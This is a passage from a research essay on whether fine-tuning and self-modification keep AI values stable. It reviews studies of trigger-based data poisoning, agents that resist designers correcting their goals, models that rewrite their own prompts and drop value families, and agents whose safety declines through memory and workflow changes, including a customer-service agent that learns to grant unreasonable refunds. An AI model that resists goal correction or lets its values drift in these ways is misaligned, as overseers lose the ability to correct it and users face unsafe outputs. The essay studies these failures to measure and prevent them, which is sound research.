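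Their explanation resembles the toy calculation for financial advice. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger (here, the name Michael) always occur together, so the model can attribute the trait to either. It favours the task, and the trait doesn't appear in ordinary conversation because the task doesn't. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. In a simple regression model, the share of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger is

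L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)],

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their tasks are. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%.

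Less similar clean data should have a smaller effect, and in the cheating experiment it did. Replacing the clean examples with general instructions reduced misalignment from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with maths problems reduced it to 6.0%. But the regression model doesn't explain why another model, Gemma 3, learned to answer in German without any clean data when it was trained on enough poisoned lists.

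A developer who tolerated misalignment of up to 10% would accept the fully poisoned dataset and reject the diluted one. As the share of poisoned data rises from zero to 100%, the outcome changes from acceptable to unacceptable and back. Two crossings make the boundary more complicated than a single threshold, but not fractal. In the regression model, with the total number of examples fixed, L rises to one peak and then falls, so it crosses any threshold at most twice, and neither crossing has finer structure at smaller scales.

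Clarke and colleagues also varied the training data, which are part of the update map. A basin is a set of starting states, so their result doesn't describe one. They found that two datasets that each pass a safety test alone can be harmful when mixed in a single training run. If the same happens when a model trains on one after the other, a company that makes a thousand changes can't establish that they are safe together by testing each one separately.

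## What happens when an agent modifies itself

In the fine-tuning experiments, people chose the training data. An agent that chooses its own changes can reject those that would damage its values. This might add a restoring force, but it might also protect any mistakes already in those values. Most of the theory starts from Omohundro's argument that an agent will protect its goals.

### When self-modification is harmless

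*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into theorems. In its model, an agent acts on the world at every step and also chooses either the goals or the policy (the rule that picks its actions) that it will have at the next step. It can rewrite itself completely at any time. How it uses this power depends on how it evaluates possible futures.

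| Type of agent | Judges the future by | Expects future actions to come from | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Its present or future policy | Adopts goals that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy | Is indifferent to changes, so may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

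Suppose a chess-playing agent gets a reward of 1 for each win and wins half its games. It finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives every outcome a reward of 1, but it would then stop trying and win only a tenth of its games. A hedonistic agent judges the change by the new goal, so it expects 1 per game instead of 0.5 and makes the change. A realistic agent judges it by the current goal, so it expects 0.1 instead of 0.5 and leaves its goal alone.

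Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, then at every step t

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

Here h is everything that has happened so far, π₁ is the original policy, π_t is the policy the agent has adopted by step t, and Q₁ is the expected success by the original goals. The two sides are equal because an optimal agent never takes a suboptimal action, and adopting a worse policy would be one. The result covers only situations the agent reaches.

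As under the preserving rule, this makes the agent's goals stable but doesn't make them an attractor. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if the designers made a mistake in the original goals, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. Its choices therefore don't move its goals back toward the intended ones, and may make it harder for the designers to do so. Hedonistic agents do have something like an attractor, but an undesirable one, because they would move from almost any starting goals to goals that everything satisfies.

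The proof also assumes that the agent's goals concern only what happens in the world, not which changes it makes to itself. Christiano's corrigible agent violates this assumption because its overseers care whether it accepts changes to its goals. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an agent that corrects itself, but it shows that rationality alone won't produce one.

### Small errors of judgement

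No real agent chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when an agent is only nearly optimal, meaning that its expected total reward at the start is within ε of the best possible. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the agent discounts later ones, so that a reward one step away counts for a fraction d of the same reward now. Measured from step t onwards, the expected loss from self-modification is at most

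min(ε/d^(t−1), 1/(1 − d)).

The second term is the total reward available, so a loss of that size means losing all of it. The first term grows exponentially because the agent gives little weight to losses far in the future. A loss of size L at step t counts for only d^(t−1)L when evaluated at step 1, and the agent is nearly optimal as long as that product stays below ε.

Suppose d = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, so the total available reward is 10 and the initial error is a thousandth of that. The permitted loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps, reaching 10% of the available reward at step 45 and all of it at step 67. An agent could behave perfectly for 66 steps, then turn itself into one that does everything wrong, and still have counted as nearly optimal when it started. Making its choices a thousand times more accurate would delay the earliest possible collapse only to step 133. Making the agent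 more patient helps more. With d = 0.99 and the original ε, the collapse can't come before step 918.

If instead the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by at most ε in every situation, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − d) at any time, or 2% of the available reward in the same example. This loss doesn't grow, because the agent rejects changes that look worse by its slightly wrong goals, but it doesn't shrink either. The bound requires the goals to be nearly right everywhere, so it doesn't cover the narrow spike of error in Cross and colleagues' proof.

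Tětek and colleagues derive worst cases, which an agent can come close to, but they don't estimate how often agents would do so. They also assume that the agent can make any change to itself and that no human corrects it. They suggest that an agent aware of its own limitations might be more reluctant to modify itself, although the same errors could affect its reasoning about those limitations.

### Correction against selection

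An agent that improves itself may generate several candidate successors and keep the ones that perform best. Selection then pushes its values towards whatever performs well, while overseers try to push them back. Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, models this contest in a population of agents, where agents that gain more resources have more influence on the population's average goal:

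dk̄/dt = −γ(k̄ − k*) + Vg.

Here k̄ is the average goal and k* is the target. γ is the strength of correction and plays the same role as k in the correcting rule. V measures how much the agents' goals vary, and g points in the direction that selection favours. Correction stabilises the target only if γ exceeds the fastest rate at which selection makes a deviation grow.

Suppose two numbers describe the average deviation from the target, one for flattery and one for resource-seeking. Without correction, selection makes the flattery deviation grow at a rate of 0.1 and the resource-seeking deviation at a rate of 0.3. With a correction rate of γ = 0.2, a deviation of 0.1 in flattery shrinks to 0.014 after 20 units of time, while the same deviation in resource-seeking grows to 0.74. A developer who watched only the sum of the two might miss this growth at first, because the sum rises only from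 0.20 to 0.23 in the first five units. With γ = 0.4, both deviations shrink.

A stable system can still be imperfectly aligned. If selection also adds a constant push of 0.02 towards resource-seeking, the deviation settles at 0.02/(0.4 − 0.3) = 0.2. Either increasing γ to 0.5 or halving the push halves this deviation, but only removing the push brings it to zero. Qian concludes that developers should change what the environment rewards before spending more on oversight. He adds that when different parts of a goal affect one another, a deviation can grow for a while before it shrinks.

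The equation did poorly when Qian tested it on populations of Claude Opus 4.8 agents. It assumes that agents keep a range of goals, but in all 72 runs the goals became too similar for it to apply. The populations settled into one of a few patterns, and changing the incentives or the strength of correction had little effect until the population switched abruptly to another pattern. Near one of these switches, weakening the reward for deviation brought every run to perfect alignment, while strengthening correction had no effect. Qian treats this result as exploratory and now regards the equation as mathematics with no known application to language models. The abrupt switches fit a system with several attractors better than they fit the smooth response the equation predicts.

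### Models that edit their own prompts

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models tools to rewrite their own system prompts and let them decide when to stop. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted the draft or declared that it had finished. Stroganov gave the models complete freedom, asked them to make themselves happier, or asked them to make themselves better. Each model did three runs under each of these three instructions, for a total of 54.

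Both Claude models always stopped, usually after a few edits, while GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine runs. Most runs had a limit of 20 edits, but Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 and it still didn't stop. In the runs that asked for a better version, Stroganov also checked whether edits had improved the answers by having the model, under its old prompt, compare answers written under the old and new prompts. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers changed.

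| Model | Runs that stopped | Drafts rejected | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

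A model that declares itself finished may not have reached an attractor. It has stopped applying the update map, so its prompt stays the same whether or not it would have recovered from a disturbance. Stroganov also found that stopping depended partly on the instruction. Models stopped in 15 of 18 runs when the instruction gave them complete freedom, but in only 7 of 18 when it told them to make themselves better.

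The values the models wrote down were fairly stable. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first edit, and no model wrote a prompt that favoured deception or the pursuit of power. But 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of four core families of values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) at some point. Stroganov detected these families by searching for keywords, so some losses may only be changes in wording. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." This removed every keyword for helpfulness and uncertainty, but the model may have been just as helpful afterwards.

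Stroganov compared the final prompts to see whether each model tended toward its own set of values. The overlap between two prompts is the number of value families they share, divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.59 for two runs of the same model and 0.48 for runs of different models. This difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. If two prompts each mention eight families, sharing six gives an overlap of 0.60 and sharing five gives 0.45, so two runs of the same model shared roughly one more value family than runs of different models. GPT-5.1 was the most consistent model, with an overlap of 0.77 between its runs.

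Even this consistency may come from the weights, which never changed. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without a self-written prompt. Each model's final prompts were more similar to its own answers than to the other models' answers, although for Grok-4 the difference was only 0.03. If the same weights write every new prompt, they can keep restoring the same values to it, but this would not protect those values against changes to the weights themselves.

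The experiment also can't show how wide a basin is, because every run started from the same empty prompt. Similar endings from one starting point don't show whether a model would recover from a bad value in its prompt, and nobody inserted one to test this.

The 101-edit run is weaker evidence of stability than its length suggests. GPT-4o replaced about 30% of the distinct words in a typical edit, often by swapping one grand adjective for another, such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded". The judge found no reliable difference between old and new answers at any of the 20 edits tested in GPT-4o's improvement runs. The prompt's wording seems to have changed a lot with little effect on behaviour, as often happens with random changes to a model's weights. The run is therefore little evidence of what one consequential edit would do.

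In other runs, the models changed more than the list of values suggests. In one run, GPT-4o was asked to make itself happier and had removed every reference to being an AI by its tenth edit. In another run with the same goal, Gemini-3 Pro rewrote itself as a gardener, a weaver, a prism and a resonance, and kept returning to these personas after criticising the ones in between. An attractor can be a cycle like this instead of a single state, but 20 edits are too few to show that the cycle would last.

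The models were also poor judges of their own changes. GPT-5.1 chose to adopt a new prompt, yet preferred its old one more than twice as often as the new one. Across 631 notes about their edits and tests, no model considered that an apparent improvement might be due to chance, or repeated a test to check. Such overconfidence would weaken any restoring force from the agent.

### Drift over improvement cycles

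*SAHOO* followed a single model, Qwen3-8B, through up to 20 cycles of revising its answers to 189 tasks. After each cycle, it compared the new answer with the original using the index

0.38s + 0.29d + 0.21f + 0.12v,

where s measures the change in meaning, d the change in the overall distribution of answers, f the change in format and v the change in vocabulary. An index above 0.44 counted as excessive drift.

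| Tasks | Average drift index | Improvement in quality | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.320 | 18.3% | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.330 | 16.8% | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.354 | 3.8% | 170 |

Average drift rose at first and levelled off after three to five cycles, as we would expect if some restoring force balanced the changes. But the experiment stopped a task when its index passed the limit, which partly explains the low averages, and it included no comparison without these safeguards. It is also unclear how many tasks converged, because the paper gives the share as 91.5% in one place and 27.5% in another.

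The index also measures any change in answers, good or bad, so a model scores as having drifted if it replaces a false answer with a true one and scores zero if it repeats the same false answer 20 times. The rule violations are more informative about values. Of the 170 violations in the truthfulness tasks, 91 were fabrications, even though the model was supposed to be making its answers more truthful. The rules were easier to keep in code and mathematics, perhaps because those tasks have clearer tests of success.

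### Agents that change while they work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents respond to harmful requests, which neither Stroganov's value counts nor the drift index measures. It compared agents before and after they changed their own weights, memory or workflow to get better at their tasks. Safety generally declined, although nobody was trying to make the agents unsafe.

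In the experiments that changed model weights, models generated their own coding tasks and trained on the solutions. Shao and colleagues tracked two of these models for 200 training steps, and their safety scores declined gradually. The training data contained no openly harmful material, so the decline resembles the loss of safety after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the models had never had full alignment training and so had less safety to lose, but an aligned version of Llama 3.1 also became less safe after training on model-generated planning tasks. An agent trained to operate a computer lost its tendency to refuse harmful instructions and avoid phishing websites.

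Changes to memory had a large effect without any change to the weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down the strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with its notes in the prompt. The experiment only compared prompts with and without the notes, so some of this drop may come from adding any long text about coding. Stroganov's keyword search would probably have missed the danger, because notes about fixing software needn't mention values.

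The workflow experiment shows how selection for performance can change a system even when its parts stay the same. An automatic search spent 20 rounds looking for a better way to organise calls to one language model. The best design asked the model for three independent solutions and then had it combine or choose between them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the final step tended to select more detailed solutions, which were often more dangerous when the request was harmful. This drift fits Qian's term Vg because the system varied its answers and kept those with a feature that usually helps.

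Shao and colleagues then tried to reverse the damage by changing the prompts. They told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, and they added an instruction to consider safety to the final step of the workflow.

| What had changed | Refusals before | After self-modification | After the repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
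| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

Further safety training also restored only part of what a self-trained model had lost. In all these cases the researchers supplied the correction, so the results don't show that the agents would have repaired themselves. Prompts can sometimes help much more, though. When agents turned software from the internet into tools, the best model rejected only 7% of the projects that contained hidden malicious code, but it rejected 69% after an explicit instruction to check for danger. That failure seems to have been mostly inattention to safety, not a change in values.

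Memory can also change an agent suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 50, but by round 60 its safety had collapsed. In between, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. Each refund could then earn another high rating and strengthen the habit, like the amplifying updates in the solvable example of a riddled basin.

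If the agent had refused that one customer, it might have stayed safe for much longer. Two nearly identical agents could therefore end up behaving very differently if a tiny difference between them changed one early decision. But this was a single simulated run, and another unreasonable customer might have caused the same collapse ten rounds later. The agents would then differ only in when they failed, and the collapse would be evidence of a thin basin, or no basin at all, rather than a riddled one.

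## How fine-tuning experiments could measure the basin

Researchers would have to run near-copies of the customer-service agent side by side to learn whether one would have avoided the agent's collapse. Most of the methods they need already exist in research on image classifiers and physical systems.

### Pairs of nearly identical models

An experiment on values could build on the paired training runs that Kwok and colleagues call "spawn-and-perturb" and on Ly and Gong's method of varying the distance between twins to find the uncertainty exponent φ.

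1. Take an aligned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) and choose a set of starting points around it.
2. For each starting point, make a twin whose weights differ by a distance ε.
3. Give both twins the same long sequence of updates in the same order.
4. Classify each end state by the model's values.
5. Record f(ε), the share of pairs whose members end differently, then repeat with ε ten times smaller, and so on. The slope of log f(ε) against log ε is φ.

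The choice of starting points affects the measured slope. Suppose the checkpoint is inside a basin with a smooth edge 0.01 away. Every pair closer together than that ends in the same place, so f(ε) is zero and has no slope. φ = 1 appears only in an average over starting points that include some near the edge. To find the edge, researchers could train a misaligned version of the checkpoint and start pairs at points along the line between the two sets of weights. They should also test pairs at the checkpoint, where a riddled basin would still produce splits.

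The sequence of updates should resemble what a company might do over two years, with everyday instructions, narrow tasks, some safety training and some bad data. If the sequence is so harsh that every model ends up misaligned, or so mild that none does, no pair can end up with one model aligned and the other misaligned. Researchers would therefore need pilot runs to find a sequence with mixed results, and their findings would apply only to similar sequences.

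"The same updates" can also mean two things. Researchers can fix all the data in advance, or they can fix only the rule and the random numbers and let each model write or choose its own training examples. Riddling is more plausible in the second case, and running both versions would test this.

Some pairs should have no difference at all. Any split between identical twins must come from the hardware or from the scoring, and even a small amount of such noise can imitate riddling. Suppose a judge mislabels 2% of end states at random. Two models with the same true outcome then get different labels in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.9% of pairs. If the boundary is smooth and the true f(ε) falls from 10% to 0.001% over four powers of ten, the measured value falls only from 13% to 3.9%, and a line through those two points gives φ ≈ 0.13. The control pairs reveal the noise level q, so researchers can recover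 the true value as

f = (measured f − q)/(1 − 2q).

When the true f is far below q, though, the result of this subtraction is mostly sampling error, so reducing the noise is better than correcting for it.

### What each position predicts

The exponent can't distinguish a broad attractor from a thin basin, because both have smooth edges. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how many models keep their values and whether a model recovers after being perturbed.

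To test recovery, they could briefly train one twin on bad data until its value score drops by a chosen amount, leave the other alone, and then give both the same ordinary updates. Let g be the gap between their value scores. The ratio

R = g(end)/g(start)

falls towards 0 if something removes the deviation, stays near 1 if the models simply preserve what they have, and exceeds 1 if the error feeds on itself. Larger and larger pushes would locate the tipping point. But the gap could also close because the new data teach both models the same thing, as may have happened when Huang and colleagues reused their preparatory dataset. The untouched twin therefore has to stay close to its original values too. If the twins converge on each other and away from those values, the attractor is somewhere else.

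The direction in which the twins differ also matters. Chen and colleagues' method in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* produces random, fine-tuning and worst-case directions of equal length. Kwok and colleagues approximate fine-tuning with less compute by using the gradient from one extra batch of training data. They found that networks were generally more stable against random changes than against these gradient changes, so an experiment that used only random directions would probably make the basin look safer than it is.

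The worst-case direction does the most immediate damage, but that damage may not last. A random change of the same length barely alters a language model's behaviour. Researchers should therefore compare the directions twice, once at equal length and once at equal initial change in behaviour.

| Measurement | Broad attractor | Thin basin or none | Riddled basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that keep their values | Most | Few or none | Some, scattered among the rest |
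| f(ε) at the checkpoint | Zero unless ε is large | Zero once ε is small enough | Above zero at every ε |
| f(ε) near the edge | Falls in proportion to ε | Falls in proportion to ε, if there is an edge | Hardly falls |
| Gap after a push | Closes, up to a tipping point | Stays or grows after all but tiny pushes | Closes in some pairs and grows in others |
| Direction of the difference | Models recover in every direction | A few directions do most of the damage | Tiny differences in almost any direction can split a pair |

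Measuring at the checkpoint also helps distinguish riddling from an ordinary fractal boundary. Both give a low φ near the edge, but with a fractal boundary, splits at a typical checkpoint should stop once ε is small enough.

### How many pairs it takes

If n independent pairs split with probability f, the standard error of the measured share is √(f(1 − f)/n). With 500 pairs and f = 0.10, that is 0.013, so the measurement would typically fall between about 9% and 11%. The table shows how many of 500 pairs should split at each distance if 50 split at the largest distance.

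| Distance between twins | φ = 1 | φ = 0.18 | φ = 0.08 | φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 times smaller | 5 | 33 | 42 | 50 |
| 100 times smaller | 0.5 | 22 | 35 | 50 |
| 1,000 times smaller | 0.05 | 14 | 29 | 50 |
| 10,000 times smaller | 0.005 | 10 | 24 | 50 |

Over this range, f falls ten-thousandfold if φ = 1, but only by about half if φ = 0.08. A fit to all five distances would measure a φ of 0.08 with a standard error of roughly 0.02, which is easily precise enough to rule out a smooth edge and probably enough to distinguish 0.08 from zero. Distinguishing 0.02 from zero with similar confidence would take about 15 times as many pairs.

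Number formats limit how small ε can be. Many language models store weights in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a change of one part in ten thousand usually disappears in rounding. The experiment needs at least 32-bit weights, which keep about seven digits. Even then, it can't prove that the basin is riddled, because f(ε) might start to fall at distances smaller than those tested.

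A clean result has limits too. If none of n random directions leads to failure, the share of directions that do could still be as high as

1 − 0.01^(1/n) ≈ 4.6/n

at 99% confidence. Forty-four clean directions are enough to claim that more than 90% are safe, the kind of claim Chen and colleagues made about Qwen2.5-7B. For 99%, researchers need about 460, and for 99.9% about 4,600. None of these samples would be likely to include one of a handful of dangerous directions among billions, which is why the experiment also needs fine-tuning and worst-case directions.

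### Basin stability and basin entropy

The same runs give a simpler number, the share of starting points that end with good values. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues developed this idea in 2013 under the name basin stability. For an attractor A with basin B(A),

S = μ(B(A)),

where μ is a probability distribution over the disturbances a system might suffer. If M of N random starts return to A, the estimate is M/N, with a standard error of √(S(1 − S)/N). The formula doesn't contain the number of dimensions. If 90% of 400 runs end well, the error is 1.5 percentage points, whether the model has a thousand weights or a trillion. Rare failures are more expensive, since measuring a failure rate of 1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 runs. The result also depends on μ, and a model could have a basin stability near 100% for random pushes and near zero for realistic fine-tuning.

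Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, tested the method on complicated basins by changing how many digits their computer kept. For a driven pendulum with fractal boundaries, the precision affected which attractor individual starting points reached, but the share of 1,000 starts that reached each attractor mostly stayed within one standard error. For a map with three intermingled basins, the estimated shares changed by up to 50%, in no consistent direction. Starts close to one of the attractors gave much steadier estimates.

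They suggest repeating the estimate at lower precision and comparing the change with the sampling error. For a language model, this would take little compute and could serve as a warning sign. If the model kept its values in 90% of 400 runs with 32-bit arithmetic but in 75% with 16-bit, sampling error couldn't explain the difference. But coarse rounding can also make training worse in ordinary ways, so such a difference would be a reason to run the full paired experiment rather than a replacement for it.

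Basin stability ignores how the good and bad starts are arranged. The measure in *Basin entropy*, by Daza and colleagues, captures this. It divides a region of starting points into boxes, runs about 25 starts from each and averages

Sᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ ln(1/pᵢⱼ)

over the boxes, where pᵢⱼ is the share of starts in box i that reach outcome j. Suppose there are 25 boxes and 4% of all runs end badly. If the bad runs fill one box, every box has a single outcome and the basin entropy is zero. If each box contains one bad run, the basin entropy is about 0.17. Basin stability is 96% in both cases.

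For boxes of side ε, the basin entropy is approximately

Σₖ bₖ ε^(φₖ) ln mₖ,

where bₖ describes the size of boundary k, φₖ is its uncertainty exponent and mₖ is the number of outcomes that meet there. A single measurement can't separate these three influences, so researchers would have to repeat it with smaller boxes. Random errors by the judge also raise the entropy, because they mix the labels in every box.

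Daza and colleagues add a test that needs only one box size. If the average entropy of the boxes with mixed outcomes exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), the boundary must be fractal. With only two outcomes, however, no box's entropy can exceed ln 2, so a study that sorts models into "aligned" and "misaligned" could not detect a fractal boundary this way. A study that distinguished several kinds of misalignment, such as deception and flattery, might detect one.

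Another check is whether a second neural network can learn to predict which outcome each starting point leads to. *On the approximation of basins of attraction using deep neural networks* (Shena, Kaloudis and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to predict which of two resting states the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, would reach from a given start. The network was right 97% of the time when the border was simple and about 88% after fractal regions had spread, and its accuracy fell as the basin entropy rose. For a language model, the inputs could be positions along two or three chosen directions in weight space. Data from more fine-tuning runs should keep improving the predictions if the border is smooth, but would soon stop helping in a riddled region. A predictor can also fail because it is badly designed.

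### Volumes and learning coefficients

Researchers already have ways to estimate how much room a trained network has around it. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, define a neighbourhood as all the weights one can reach from the network in a straight line before its answers change by more than a set amount. They measure that change by the KL divergence, a standard distance between two sets of predicted probabilities. To estimate the volume, they pick k random directions uᵢ, find the distance r(uᵢ) to the edge in each, and calculate

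volume ≈ (A/dk) Σᵢ r(uᵢ)^d,

where d is the number of weights and A is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions.

Raising each distance to the power of d gives the longest directions far more weight than the rest. In a network with only 1,000 weights, a direction in which the edge is 1% further away counts about 21,000 times as much. A small sample almost always misses the longest directions, so the typical estimate is millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often, using information that a common training algorithm already stores, but they don't know how close it gets to the true value. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that a network drawn from its random starting distribution has a 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of behaving like the trained one.

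Comparisons between networks may be more useful than such totals. The estimated volume shrank during training, and an image classifier deliberately trained to generalise badly had a smaller estimated volume than an ordinary one. The researchers hope that similar estimates could one day reveal backdoors or scheming. To apply the method to values, one could count only changes in a model's answers about honesty or oversight.

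Even so, this would measure a safe region rather than its basin. Scherlis and Belrose make the same distinction, using "basin" for all the weights that flow towards a region during training. Their search for the region's edge could also step over the narrow unsafe patches that riddling would consist of. They suggest a future version that would measure the volume of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after training. That would be the volume of a basin, at least for a fixed number of updates.

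The local learning coefficient describes how quickly the room around a network shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a minimum of the loss and consider V(c), the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within c of that minimum. In the simplest case

V(c) ∝ c^λ,

and λ is the coefficient. For the loss w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so halving the tolerance halves the volume. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and halving the tolerance removes only about 16% of the volume. A lower λ means that there are more ways to change the weights without affecting the loss.

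The exponent λ describes the loss very close to one set of weights, while the exponent φ describes where different starting points end up after training. A network could have a low λ and still sit in a thin or riddled basin.

Nobody can calculate V(c) directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ as

λ̂ = (N/ln N) [average L(w) − L(w*)].

Here N is the number of training examples, w* is the trained network's weight vector, and the average is over the weights w that a sampling program visits near w*. The program takes noisy gradient steps, with an added term that pulls it back towards w*.

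The estimated coefficient depends heavily on the sampler. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varied only the tether strength for one trained model and found that the estimate changed log-linearly with it. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), the standard sampler can produce plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning, while a version that adapts its step size to each weight fails visibly when the steps are too large. Model size is another problem. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), the sampler moved well beyond the local region, so the paper treats nearly 50,000 of its measurements as responses to larger disturbances. For now, the coefficient is probably most useful for comparing checkpoints of one model under identical settings.

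### Which differences grow

Volumes describe a network before further training, whereas the training Jacobian describes what training does to small differences between starting points. This is the matrix

J = ∂θ(T)/∂θ(0),

which shows how each final weight after T updates responds to a small change in each starting weight. Its singular values give the factors by which training stretches or shrinks differences in particular directions.

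Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, calculated the training Jacobian for a digit classifier with 4,810 weights. Training magnified differences in the initial weights along about 500 directions, shrank them along about 750 and left them almost unchanged along about 3,000. Differences along those 3,000 directions had practically no effect on the network's answers to ordinary test images, but they did affect its answers to white noise and to images with inverted colours.

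If language models behave similarly, some differences between twins could survive every update, go undetected in ordinary tests and affect behavior only in situations unlike anything in training. Gillen's hidden faults would look like this. A paired experiment should therefore include some very unusual questions in its value tests.

A full Jacobian for a model with 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10^19 entries. The pairs offer a cheaper substitute, since researchers can score both twins regularly during training and calculate the growth rate of the gap between their values over each stretch of T updates:

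rate = (1/T) ln[g(t + T)/g(t)].

A gap that narrows from 4 points to 3 over 32 updates has an exponential rate of about −0.009 per update. This rate is analogous to a finite-time transverse exponent, which measures growth away from an invariant subspace over a limited period. If gaps in values shrank on average but often grew for a while, as differences did in Ly and Gong's four-weight network, updates would at least have the mixed effect that riddling requires.

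The substitute is weaker than the original because nobody has found an invariant subspace for good values. It also becomes meaningless once the value gap is smaller than the measurement noise, and even a correct rate doesn't predict where the models will end up. Researchers also can't replace the value gap with the distance between the twins' weights, although that distance is much easier to measure. In fine-tuned language models, Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between that distance and the loss barrier between the twins.

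### False boundaries and unfinished runs

The way researchers label the end states affects whether a pair counts as split. Suppose value scores run from 0 to 100 and anything below 50 counts as misaligned. Twins that score 49 and 51 would count as split although they are almost the same. If many runs end near 50, a little noise will flip labels at every ε, and f(ε) will look flat even when there are no separate attractors.

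Researchers should therefore look at the scores before choosing a cutoff. If good and bad values are separate end states, most models should score high or low, with few in between. The estimate of φ should also change little when the cutoff changes. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports such a check for ordinary fine-tuning. Across four models and three tasks, moving the cutoff from 50 to 90 changed the misalignment rates but not the pattern before and after fine-tuning.

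A continuous score avoids the cutoff. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses fixed pairs of aligned and misaligned answers and measures how much fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of the misaligned answer relative to the aligned one. This needs no judge or random sampling, so identical twins on deterministic hardware should get identical scores. But the score can miss differences in what models write. Models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice had nearly equal shifts on the validation answers (0.290, 0.296 and 0.290), while 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their own answers were misaligned. The fixed answers also came from the medical model, so the score may be best at detecting that model's kind of misalignment.

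With a continuous score, researchers can fit a power law to the average gap between twins, as Ly and Gong did for the share of differing predictions. They caution that the fitted exponent doesn't measure the geometry of a basin, and they count a result as riddling-like only if the exponent is near zero and the differences are substantial. A mean gap of 3 points could come from every pair differing by 3 points, or from one pair in twenty differing by 60 while the rest match. Only the second case looks like a riddled basin, so a report of the experiment should include the whole distribution of gaps.

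Free-form answers are still worth testing, but the results are noisy. Rao and colleagues collected 400 answers per test and counted one as misaligned if a judge scored it below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. If a fifth of a model's answers are misaligned, the measured rate has a standard error of 2 percentage points, and the rates for two identical models will typically differ by about 3 points. Experiments also need more than one kind of test. Rao and colleagues found no strong signal on a standard benchmark of harmful requests, because emergent misalignment mostly affected answers to harmless questions.

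Using several judges would reduce labelling errors. If three judges each mislabel 5% of end states independently, their majority vote mislabels 0.7%, and the share of identical twins that appear to split falls from 9.5% to 1.4%. Judges built on similar models probably share some mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

The last source of false splits is the length of the run. If one twin would fail at update 950 and the other at update 1,050, a run of 1,000 updates records a split, but a run of 2,000 records two failures. Researchers could score every pair after 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 updates. A split that disappears because both twins fail suggests a thin basin or none, while one that disappears because both recover suggests a broad basin. Splits that last through all three checks are the best evidence of separate end states, though a slow enough drift could still produce the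 same result.

### A first version with small adapters

The full experiment, with 500 pairs at each of five distances in three directions, needs 15,000 training runs, not counting controls. A version that uses less compute could follow Rao and colleagues, who froze an open model's weights and trained only a rank-1 adapter, a pair of vectors whose product is added to a weight matrix. The adapter has thousands of numbers instead of billions, so using 32-bit precision for it takes almost no extra computing resources.

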